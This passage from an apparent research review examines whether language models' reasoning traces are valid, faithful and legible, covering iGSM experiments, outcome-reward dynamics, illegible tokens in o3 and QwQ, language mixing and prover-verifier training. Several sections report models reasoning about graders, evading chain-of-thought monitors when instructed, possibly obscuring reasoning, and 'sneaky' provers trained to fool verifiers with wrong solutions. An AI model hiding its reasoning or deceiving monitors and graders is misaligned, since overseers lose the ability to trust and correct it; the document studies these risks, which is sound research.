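Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested validity with iGSM, a program that generates artificial school mathematics problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that. The number of salivary glands per manatee equals the number of manatees per marsh. The question is how many organs a marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder on division by 23 counts. Paraphrased, the correct trace is:

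> Ilea per manatee: 18. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21. Salivary glands per manatee: 21. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 16. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 14.

A program checks that the trace defines each quantity before using it, that each step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct and that the last step addresses the question. Suppose a step should add the number of salivary glands to the number of ilea, but the trace adds the number of manatees per marsh to the ilea instead. The sum would be the same, because the values for salivary glands and manatees per marsh are both 21, but the program would reject the trace for using the wrong input.

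The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch, using only valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems of each length.

| Operations needed | Answers that were correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 366 of these, the fault was visible in the trace itself, such as a symbol the model had never defined. In the other 384, the fault showed only when the program compared the trace with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues infer that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid derivation as problems get harder, and that traces that are reliable on familiar tasks may not be on unfamiliar ones.

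The 31.6% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary mathematics, because errors in iGSM are unusually likely to leave the final answer correct. iGSM has only 23 possible values, and zeros are common. At 23 operations, 377 of the traces used a wrong input somewhere. In 234 of them, the wrong input had the right value or gave the same result, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. But right answers with wrong steps also occur in ordinary mathematics. According to *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, the ProcessBench study found that invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

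Many of the invalid iGSM traces may still be faithful. If a model uses the wrong 21, it reaches the right answer through its mistake, and the trace records that accurately. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness.

Clearer signs of unfaithfulness come from models trained on traces from unrelated problems. These models correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations, although their traces had nothing to do with the question. At 15 operations, their accuracy was about 20%, not far above the roughly 15% that a model would get by always answering 0. A trace may therefore play no part in solving a short problem. On a long problem, the model needs its trace more but is also more likely to make mistakes in it.

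A tidy trace can also mislead readers about whether a model plans, because the tidiness may come from the traces it was trained on. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

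They also changed the question to ask about a different quantity from the one the problem was built around. The original model sometimes still computed quantities that only the old question required. On 20-operation problems, the share of correct answers with unnecessary quantities rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on a version with more irrelevant information. This weakens the case that the model plans but does not refute it, since more than 90% of the traces with correct answers still included no unnecessary quantities.

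### Coherent steps and valid solutions

A trace can make sense from line to line and still solve the wrong problem. For example, if the problem asks for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5, the trace "7 times 100 is 700, which is a multiple of 5, so the remainder is 0" contains no arithmetic mistake, but it multiplies 7 by 100 instead of raising 7 to the 100th power.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, argue that reinforcement learning makes traces more coherent locally without making them valid overall. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with an outcome reward. GPT-4o translated each response into formal logic and checked it for false premises, misapplied rules, wrong arithmetic and answers in the wrong format. The researchers counted a trace as coherent if it had none of these errors and its answer was correct.

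Coherence rose to as much as 96% on questions the model answered correctly both before and after training. On questions it answered correctly only after training, coherence rose from 0% to about 85%. The starting figure was 0% by definition, because a trace with a wrong answer could not count as coherent.

Because of the same rule, the experiment cannot reveal coherent traces that lead to wrong answers, and Samineni and colleagues did not measure validity separately. GPT-4o's labels were also only 57.8% accurate on examples that people had annotated. The list of errors includes misreading the problem and skipping necessary steps, so a trace that really passed would be close to valid. The distinction between coherence and validity is sound, but these results do not show that reinforcement learning improves one without the other.

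*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) used the same model and dataset and did measure validity, though on only 45 questions. Before training, 56% of the traces were valid. After training with an outcome reward, 40% were, but the difference is only seven questions and could be chance. Training with a reward for matching the steps of a reference solution produced the highest accuracy on the full test set, 64%, but only 22% of the traces were valid. The drop from 56% to 22% is harder to attribute to chance.

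Palandye and colleagues suggest that rewarding steps separately encourages reasoning that is plausible step by step but inconsistent as a whole. GPT-4o often found contradictions in these traces, which fits this explanation. However, the share of steps that matched the reference also fell, from 79% to 64%, so the individual steps had not become more reliable. It is safer to conclude only that a model's accuracy can rise while its traces become less valid.

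### When an unfaithful trace is good enough

An explanation can be useful even if it does not show how the answer was reached. Textbook proofs rarely record how a mathematician found the result, but students still learn from them.

A reader who can check the steps doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. If every step of the thorough trace is correct, the remainder is 1, however the model got there. This is why Kirchner and colleagues could leave aside how their prover reached its solution. A student learning a method doesn't need to know either, provided the trace is valid. A student who learned from an invalid manatee trace to add the wrong 21 would probably get the next problem wrong.

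The reply is weaker for someone who wants to learn how to find solutions. That person needs to know which idea led to the solution or which check exposed the mistake, and the critics in Du and colleagues' study were worst at identifying such steps in correct responses.

A readable trace is little help to a reader who cannot check the steps. The iGSM results show that a model can give a right answer after writing wrong steps, and the model may not have needed the steps to reach its answer.

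The reply fails when the reader wants to know about the model rather than the problem. A developer trying to fix a recurring mistake could spend a long time correcting a step in the trace that never affected the answer. In the experiment with hints, a user who wanted an independent opinion would mostly have been getting the expert's opinion, even if every paragraph of the deliberation was sensible and the user found it a helpful discussion of the conflict.

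## What outcome rewards do to reasoning traces

A trace can confuse every outside reader and still earn the full outcome reward. On average, the training update has no built-in tendency to make traces strange or to make strange traces clear again. Whether traces stay readable therefore depends on the rest of the training, which developers mostly keep secret.

### How the update treats each token

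Write x for the problem, a for the model's answer and θ for the model's parameters. The reward R(x, a) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training tries to maximise

J(θ) = E[R(x, a)]

where E is the average over problems and over the traces and answers that the model samples.

To raise J, training moves θ in the direction of the gradient, ∇J. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the gradient works out as

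∇J(θ) = E[(R(x, a) − b) · Σ_t ∇ log π(o_t | x, o₁, …, o_{t−1})]

Here o₁, o₂, … are the tokens of the trace and answer in order, and π is the probability the model assigns to each one. The baseline b, often the average reward over several attempts at the same problem, makes the estimate less noisy.

The factor R − b is outside the sum, so every token in a response gets the same weight. In the earlier example, 12 of 16 attempts at the remainder problem were correct, so that weight is 0.25 in a correct attempt and −0.75 in a wrong one. If the garbled trace is among the correct attempts, "kettle" gets the same weight as the digits of the cycle. No other term depends on whether an outside reader can understand the trace.

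Even when every token in a trace has the same weight, training changes some tokens' scores more than others. The change is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so the score of a surprising token can change a lot, while that of an almost certain one barely changes. Jose cites a finding that reinforcement learning can work better when it ignores the 80% of tokens the model was most certain about. Much of a trace may therefore contribute little to what the model learns.

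Suppose the word "kettle" has no effect on the answer. Over many attempts it should appear at the same rate in correct and wrong responses, so its weights cancel. If it appears in three of the 12 correct attempts and one of the four wrong ones, the weights add up to 3 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 0. But in a single batch it might appear in four correct attempts and no wrong ones, for a total of 1, and training would make it slightly more likely. The next batch could reverse this. If it doesn't, "kettle" will appear more often in the model's traces, and the model may learn to continue well from text that contains it. Removing the word could then make the model perform worse, even though the word never meant anything.

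### What holds traces near ordinary language

The strongest influence on how legible the traces are is probably the model's starting point. A model that has learned from human text gives most of its probability to ordinary sentences. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples, and the model may never sample a strange but effective notation.

Developers can make reasoning traces more readable by fine-tuning the model on clean traces before or after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this for R1, and Alibaba did it in two stages for Qwen3, one of them after some reinforcement learning. Readable traces from either model are therefore weak evidence about what an outcome reward would do alone.

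Many training runs also include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as a KL penalty:

J(θ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, KL measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that at some point in a trace the starting model gave "kettle" a probability of 0.0001 and the current model gives it 0.01. Writing the word then adds ln(100), or about 4.6, to the sampled penalty before multiplication by β. If β is 0.001, the cost is under 0.005, which is tiny next to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty also has nothing to do with readability as such. If the starting model writes badly, the penalty helps to preserve the bad writing.

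### What pulls them away

Some researchers have tried to produce unreadable reasoning by applying different pressures to two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A high sampling temperature worked best. At a temperature of 1.5, with an extra reward for unpredictable text, nonsense words spread through the traces while accuracy on school word problems held steady or rose. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or dropping the extra reward removed most or all of the nonsense. The calculations between the nonsense words remained readable, so the models seem to have learned to ignore them.

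The same researchers reversed the KL penalty, which rewarded the model for moving away from its starting point. The model often solved the problem in clear language and then added hundreds of punctuation marks, an easy way to be different without risking the answer. At a low temperature, models trained with the reversed penalty often stayed readable throughout.

Length penalties are a more realistic pressure, because developers pay for every token. One version used in these experiments was

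reward = R − 0.002 × |n − n*|

where n is the length of the response and n* is the target, both in tokens. A response 100 tokens over the target loses 0.2, so leaving out words that the model doesn't need can pay. In one run with a target of 50 tokens, the model ended up writing almost exactly 50 tokens with hardly any useful reasoning in them. In another, the researchers lowered the target gradually. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text was generally still legible. The models gave up reasoning and did not find a shorthand for it.

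That is mildly reassuring, but larger models could be better at compression. A length penalty's milder effects, such as writing "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining", would also barely register as illegible. A length target that is too long can also make traces less legible. Someone penalised a 4-billion-parameter model for straying from about 1,000 tokens on forecasting questions, where its traces had been getting shorter, and the model padded them with rambling near-nonsense. The logs no longer exist, so this is only an anecdote.

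A more capable model may also need to write less. Once it can work out the remainder of 7^100 internally, writing out the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1 no longer improves its chance of reward, and under a length penalty it reduces the reward. The trace could then shrink to "Fermat, so 1", which is readable but little help to a weaker model. This pressure seems the most likely of these to grow as models improve.

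### Mixing languages

A correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning trace is in English, Chinese or a mix of the two. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed them, and newer models sometimes do something similar. In the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), Apollo Research reported that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo also reported that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones and were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

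If mixing languages helps a model think, forcing it to use one language should lower its accuracy. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this on models that reason in Chinese and English. When tokens from the other language were blocked as the model wrote, accuracy on mathematics fell by 5.6 percentage points. R1's performance also fell slightly when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. But *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which covered 15 languages, found that restricting models to Latin or Chinese script notably raised accuracy.

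These results are compatible if the effect of a language restriction depends on which language the model has to use. The restriction may help a model that would otherwise drift into a language it knows poorly, but hurt one that is fluent in both. Blocking tokens is also a crude intervention, because it can interrupt a thought the model began in the other language. Some of the 5.6-point loss may come from such interruptions, and a model that had practised reasoning in one language might avoid it. There is real evidence that mixing languages helps, but it doesn't establish that a readable trace in one language must be less accurate.

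### Three explanations of odd text

Jose proposed three explanations for the illegible passages he found in his survey. They differ on whether and why the odd words are useful to the model that wrote them.

| Explanation | Does the source model need the odd text? | Should it work better than clear text? |
|---|---|---|
| Training artefact: unstable training damaged the model | No | No |
| Leftover tokens: the words came along with successful reasoning | Yes, but not for their meaning | No |
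| Compressed meaning: the words hold information in a private code | Yes, for their meaning | Probably |

Under the second explanation, a word like "kettle" might prompt the model to begin its next useful step without describing it. Jose called this vestigial reasoning and thought it was the most likely of the three.

To test whether the odd text was useful, he took traces from QwQ and cut each one at the first chunk that scored 6 or more for illegibility. He then gave QwQ the part before the cut and made it answer immediately. His paper reports that accuracy fell by 53%, while his summary of the paper reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers. These figures can both be right because they measure changes in different quantities. If accuracy fell from about 40% to 19%, a relative drop of roughly 53%, the share of wrong answers would rise from about 60% to 81%, a relative increase of roughly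 36%. The 40% starting point is inferred from the two reported percentages and ignores partly correct answers, but it is plausible because R1 scored close to that on the same kind of questions.

The drop is large, but the cut removes more than the odd text. Consider this invented trace:

> 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 2^100. wheel wheel kettle. The remainders go 2, 4, 3, 1. wheel. 100 is 4 × 25, so the answer is 1.

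Cutting the trace at the first "wheel" also removes the cycle and the final step. A model answering from the first sentence alone would probably do worse, even if every "wheel" was useless. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. This makes it less likely that the cut removed good text just before the odd passage, but the cut still removes any good text after it. The test also lacked a control in which clear traces were cut at the same points. If accuracy fell just as far in that control, the experiment would show only that QwQ benefits from finishing its reasoning.

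Also, some of the text that Jose cut as illegible may have been good reasoning in Chinese, given Bernick's findings about how GPT-4o scored QwQ. Removing that reasoning would explain the drop, even if meaningless words are of no use.

A better test would delete only the nonsense words, then train one copy of the model on the cleaned traces and another on the originals, but nobody seems to have run it. Without this training, a model can do worse on edited text just because it is unfamiliar. One critic of Jose's experiment was 90% confident that the cleaned traces would reduce performance by no more than 3%. Jose expected a bigger loss for traces as strange as those of OpenAI's o3, because it is hard to tell which words are useless. In one of his examples, a nearly unreadable passage contained the phrase "possibly to three product calculation", and the right answer was three. He asked a Claude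 model to explain the passage, and it could not.

Jose also ran a test relevant to compressed meaning. He had QwQ answer each question 100 times and checked whether its more legible traces were more often correct. Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions. The average correlation was 0.061, so legibility accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, but with 100 attempts per question, chance alone would often produce correlations of around 0.1 in either direction.

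If QwQ had developed a code that worked better than ordinary language, its illegible attempts should have done better than its legible ones, and they didn't. QwQ could still have developed a code that works equally well in fewer tokens. The comparison could also hide a benefit of illegible reasoning. Attempts that get stuck tend to run longer, and Jose found that later parts of traces were less legible, so the illegible attempts may have included more that were already going badly.

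In the discussion under *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose and nostalgebraist agreed that odd text may help a model more than stopping early would, yet be no better than the clear text it could have written. This distinction makes the two tests easier to reconcile. The first comparison is relevant to deleting odd passages, and the second to training a model not to write them. Jose's correlation is some evidence that QwQ would lose little from such training. His finding that traces were less legible on harder questions, even after allowing for length, fits all three explanations.

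Compressed meaning therefore has the weakest support, at least in QwQ, but the evidence does not distinguish a training artefact from leftover tokens. The explanation may also differ between models. In o3's traces, "watchers" seems to refer to human overseers, a meaning that a reader can learn from context. Long repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions" look much more like clutter.

### Whether reward models favour useful traces

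Besides a rule that checks the answer, developers can use a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A process reward model scores individual steps. If such models gave higher scores to traces that weaker models can use, training with them might improve legibility without anyone intending it.

Roytburg and colleagues checked this by comparing transfer utility with scores from three reward models across 36 combinations of source model and dataset. Two were ordinary reward models, from the Allen Institute for AI and Skywork, and the third was a process reward model for mathematics from the Qwen family. For the two ordinary models, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.26 across all traces, but shrank to −0.09 and −0.08 on the 1,761 problems that every source model solved. The process reward model's correlations were close to zero in both cases.

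Differences in accuracy probably explain the negative correlations. More accurate source models earned higher scores and also tended to have lower transfer utility, so the relation mostly disappears when every answer is correct. With only 36 points, a correlation of −0.09 is consistent with a moderate relation in either direction. The comparison of individual traces, where correlations ranged only from −0.09 to 0.02, is more convincing because it includes far more data.

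Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training with verifiable rewards optimises an incomplete objective. This is right for an outcome reward, as the formula for J shows, but the experiment with reward models adds little support. They do not show that any of these three models supplied the reward for any of the 12 source models, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rules. Ordinary reward models are also trained mainly on finished responses, so long raw traces may be unlike their training data. The process reward model was trained to score whether steps are correct, so it may give similar scores to traces that all reach the right answer. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that developers cannot rely on an off-the-shelf reward model to select traces that weaker models can use.

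### How well models follow instructions about their traces

An outcome reward gives a model no reason to obey a user who asks for a clearer trace, and most models are bad at following instructions about their own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, made by adding an instruction about the trace to problems from existing benchmarks. A model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. They often noticed in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but continued to do so.

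Larger models did somewhat better, but compliance fell as models reasoned for longer. Some of that fall could be because longer traces have more chances for a slip. If one slip makes the whole trace a failure, a model that follows the instruction in 99% of its sentences will get through 100 sentences without a slip about 37% of the time, and through 500 less than 1% of the time.

Compliance also fell during reinforcement learning. One version of OLMo-3-7B, trained only on mathematics, became less than a tenth as likely to comply. One would expect this if the reward never depends on how the trace looks. But with such narrow training, the model may have been losing its ability to follow instructions of any kind. Testing the same checkpoints on instructions about the final answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

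OpenAI welcomes the low scores because a model that cannot control its trace will have trouble hiding bad intentions from a monitor. But this lack of control is a drawback for legibility, because a weaker reader that needs more detail may not get it by asking. The tests did not ask models to explain each step clearly, however, and doing so is closer to what models already do than reasoning without capital letters.

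The low scores may already be out of date. According to the news site Forkast, the system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that compliance rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. If so, a model can retain some control over its trace after heavy reinforcement learning. The same ability could let Astra write more clearly on request or deliberately obscure its reasoning.

### What developers say about their training

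OpenAI says it remains committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning traces of its frontier models. Training can still affect the traces in other ways. OpenAI reported in a post that o3 reasoned more about tests and graders as it went through reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Some of o3's unusual vocabulary also became more common during this training. For example, "autop", as in "OpenAI autop grader", almost never appeared at first but became much more frequent.

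The most broken passages in o3's traces seem to come from its safety training, which included fine-tuning on traces, rather than from outcome rewards. Researchers who compared traces from before and after this training found that long repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer before it. If they are right, an outcome reward shifted o3's vocabulary, but later training directly on the text made it worse. OpenAI has released only a few of the earlier traces, so outsiders can check this only roughly.

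Astra's fall in monitorability may have yet another cause. The Stack quotes Astra's system card as reporting the fall "across most output token lengths", so shorter outputs cannot fully explain it. Forkast attributes less legible traces to a design called recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation internally before it writes anything. If that account is accurate, some of the change comes from Astra's architecture and would have happened under any reward. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, but it found that Astra could evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed the model to try.

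Anthropic's position has been less clear. In December 2025, it added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". But according to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has also said that it directly rewarded traces in earlier Claude models, and that models from 4.5 onwards were first trained to imitate those models' traces. Participants in the same debate say Anthropic later found that it had accidentally shown traces to the graders of several newer models. A commenter under *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* says this happened in at least 8% of training episodes. These last claims come from forum discussions, and the details may be wrong.

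Claude Mythos 5's reasoning text, like Claude Sonnet 5's, seems to be moving away from plain prose. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret than that of prior models". The change is mild, and the description doesn't include a cause.

### Whether Claude shows that drift is avoidable

Claude models have performed near the top of the field while writing mostly clear traces. Nostalgebraist takes this as a reason to doubt that capable reasoning has to become strange. On this view, a trace's legibility depends on the particular details of training, especially how the model writes when reinforcement learning begins. Traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen and several other families are also much closer to ordinary English than o3's, even though some of those models are more capable than o3. If outcome rewards reliably led to text like o3's, other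 developers' models should write that way too. The Claude 4.5 models did not become noticeably less legible after Anthropic stopped rewarding traces directly, which fits the idea that a model that writes clearly when reinforcement learning begins will stay legible.

A researcher who has studied o3's traces replies that Claude was never a fair test. Training put direct pressure on the traces of early Claude models, and later models inherited their style. The accidental exposure to graders may have added to that pressure, and training Claude to write friendly, clear answers probably also affected how it reasons. Claude's traces lacked even the clipped phrasing that a length penalty would normally produce. R1-Zero is a cleaner test because DeepSeek trained it without any fine-tuning on readable traces, and DeepSeek found its text hard to read. The researcher claims that some drift in meaning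 happens when nobody acts to prevent it, but does not claim that strange language is necessary for high performance. The researcher also thinks that easy remedies probably exist.

Nostalgebraist objects that this position is hard to test. If every legible model is assumed to result from a developer's intervention, and every illegible one is taken as the natural result, no finished model could be evidence against the position. The safety training of o3 also suggests that working directly on traces can make them worse, so a hidden intervention doesn't reliably explain clear text. The objection is fair for developers who keep their training secret. It applies less to R1-Zero, because DeepSeek described how it was trained. But R1-Zero is only one model, and although it mixed languages, its text was apparently much easier to read than o3's, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

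Claude may also have depended less on its traces than other models did. Jose noted that Claude models gained less from writing a trace, perhaps because they had less reinforcement learning for long reasoning. Epoch AI, which runs mathematics benchmarks, found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored the same on FrontierMath however much it was allowed to think, whereas GPT-5.1 did better with more thinking. More thinking helped Opus 4.5 on another mathematics test, though. Epoch suggested that on FrontierMath the model could make up for a short trace by working over several turns.

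The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests, because Claude is good evidence on only one of the questions at issue. It shows that a highly capable model can write readable traces, whatever Anthropic did to get them, which counts against the idea that outcome training makes strange text unavoidable. But Claude cannot show what an outcome reward does by itself, since several other things also shaped its traces. It also cannot show whether Claude would have been more accurate if Anthropic had left its traces alone.

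## Rewards that ask for legibility and what they cost

Anthropic could measure how much a reward for legible traces lowers Claude's accuracy, if at all, by training the model once with the reward and once without it. Many researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Researchers have made such comparisons mainly with smaller or older models, using five different rewards.

| Reward | What earns it | Text it shapes |
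|---|---|---|
| Language consistency | Words in the target language | Working trace |
| Prover-verifier | Convincing a small model of a correct solution | One text that is both working and explanation |
| Separate translator | Convincing a small model while keeping another model's answer | Separate explanation |
| Transfer | Letting a weaker model finish from part of the trace | Working trace |
| Teaching | Making a known solution seem likely to a student model | Separate explanation |

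The last column matters because a model uses its working trace to reach the answer, so training that makes the trace clearer to others could make it less useful to the model. A separate explanation doesn't carry this risk if the model writes it after reaching an answer.

### Keeping to one language

The simplest of these rewards is the one DeepSeek used to stop R1 from mixing languages. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as

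reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards. If 30 of the 200 words in an English trace are in Chinese, the number is 0.85 instead of 1. A correct answer adds 1, so using that much Chinese increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points.

Even a small language reward can also have a large effect on training. DeepSeek's algorithm compares the 16 attempts at each question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by their standard deviation. If all 16 are correct, their rewards differ only in the language score. Suppose eight contain 98% English words and eight contain 100%. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the two groups end up with scores of -1 and +1, the same as eight wrong answers and eight right ones would get.

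DeepSeek tested the effect of the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was comparable, and accuracy on a coding benchmark was slightly lower. DeepSeek plotted these results but did not state how much coding accuracy dropped. R1 is almost 100 times larger, so the reward could have affected its accuracy differently.

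A language-consistency reward probably reduces accuracy more in some target languages than in others. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) points out that DeepSeek focused almost entirely on English prompts, and it found that reinforcement learning pulls a model's reasoning back towards the language that dominated its original training data. In *Think Natively* (2025), a small multilingual model became more accurate when the researchers removed its language-consistency reward, but it then answered every question in English. The gains that *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found from restricting traces to Latin or Chinese script were on questions in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. An English-speaking reader may therefore get a consistent trace with almost no loss of accuracy, while a Hindi-speaking reader may have to accept a less accurate model.

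The reward's benefit is also narrow. "Fermat, so 1" gets the full reward, and so does the garbled trace of the remainder problem, because "wheel" and "kettle" are English words. DeepSeek describes the rewarded traces as more readable, but it measured only language consistency and accuracy, not whether readers did better with them. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* still found language mixing in R1, so the reward did not fully remove it.

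### Training a prover against a verifier

A word count cannot detect a missing or mistaken step, so Kirchner and colleagues had a small verifier judge a prover's whole solutions to school mathematics problems. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

The prover had two roles, which its prompt assigned. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role it had to write convincing wrong ones. Each round had three steps:

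1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against this verifier, until its sneaky solutions were as convincing as its correct helpful ones.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and began again, with both models reset to their starting points.

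The verifier and the prover trained on separate halves of the problems. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round appeared in its training examples in the next, so the sneaky prover had to find a new one.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In an example OpenAI published, the first-round sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the later version is all correct, so a checker has to go back to the problem to see that the first 5 should be a 3.

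The exact reward may explain part of the cost. Write V′ for the verifier's score minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. The helpful prover earned

- V′ for a correct solution with an above-average score
- −V′ for a wrong solution with an above-average score
- −1 for any other solution

Under this rule, a correct solution that is slightly less convincing than average loses 1 point, while a wrong one with a V′ of 0.5 loses only half a point. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first on purpose. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, and a very small model could easily tell them apart. They suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the styles without learning to find mistakes.

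### What people could check, and the accuracy lost

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions, allowing 45 seconds per solution, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. The solutions were evenly split between right and wrong. The researchers left out problems that the prover always solved or always failed, since these could not supply both kinds of solution.

For comparison, OpenAI also trained a prover that was rewarded only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answer. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones. By the last round of prover-verifier training, people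 could check the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before training.

The time limit probably explains some of this difference. Forty-five seconds is a short time to read a solution that works through the problem three times, even if every line is clear. A test without a limit would show how much of the difficulty came from length.

The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Both statements can be true if the model started at about 40%, and they imply that training for legibility left final accuracy about 20 points lower.

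That figure may be too high because, as Kirchner and colleagues point out, their prover had nowhere to work before it wrote the solution, so one text had to serve both the prover and its readers. They also note that they could have stopped the outcome-reward run earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to check. Comparing the two provers at 60% accuracy would show whether using the verifier achieved anything that early stopping would not.

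The human test is still the best evidence that any of these rewards helps new readers, because people had no part in the training. But its wrong solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Only a pilot study tested people on the sneaky prover's solutions, which became harder to judge in later rounds. The ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, though, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

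The verifier's size also mattered. Training went much the same way with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than this range led to weak provers that repeated themselves, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions with poor legibility. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that badly chosen settings caused these results, but the second makes sense because a verifier that can solve the problem alone does not need the prover to explain it.

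### Moving the explanation into a second model

If rewarding legibility has a drawback because one text must both solve the problem and be easy to follow, the obvious remedy is to write a separate text for each purpose. Kim and Lee first trained a solver with an outcome reward and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working for a small verifier. They used Llama-2-7B-chat for the solver and translator, Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, and 16,000 school mathematics problems.

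The translator must keep the solver's answer in its helpful role and argue for a wrong answer in its sneaky role. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. This condition is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because the translation need not follow the solver's reasoning.

They prove a theorem about the equilibria of this game, in which the verifier commits to a way of judging and the translator responds as well as it can. At an equilibrium, the helpful translator always keeps the solver's answer. The verifier accepts every helpful translation with a correct answer and rejects every text with a wrong one. The main idea of the proof is that a perfect verifier is possible in principle, so the verifier must make no errors at equilibrium. If any wrong solution could fool it, the sneaky translator would write that solution and cause an error.

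However, "correct" refers only to the final answer. A verifier that solved every problem itself and compared answers would satisfy the theorem, and the translator could then write just "Answer: 1". The theorem therefore does not guarantee readable steps. The pressure to explain comes from the verifier being too weak to solve the problems alone, which is not part of the theorem.

The accuracy results look excellent at first:

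| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original method | 22.3% |

But the translator could hardly have lost much accuracy, because its prompt included the solver's answer and told it to finish with that answer. An evaluation needs to test whether the translation is easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

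One of their examples suggests that shorter was not always better. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver calculated that 3 × 42 is 126 and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the helpful translator went straight from 126 to "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same steps and answered 126. To tell which is right, a reader has to do the missing addition. This is only one example, but the theorem allows this kind of text.

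The 22.3% for the original method implies a drop of almost 35 points, but this is poor evidence about Kirchner and colleagues' own experiment because Kim and Lee used different models, a different training algorithm and a different loss for the verifier, and also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They suggest that another main cause of the original drop may have been that the prover could not reason before writing its solution. They leave this for future work, but a straightforward test would be to let an ordinary prover think first and score only the solution that follows. Reasoning models already work in this order, so they may avoid much of the 20-point drop, though they would have to write both a trace and a solution.

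### Rewarding traces that another model can finish

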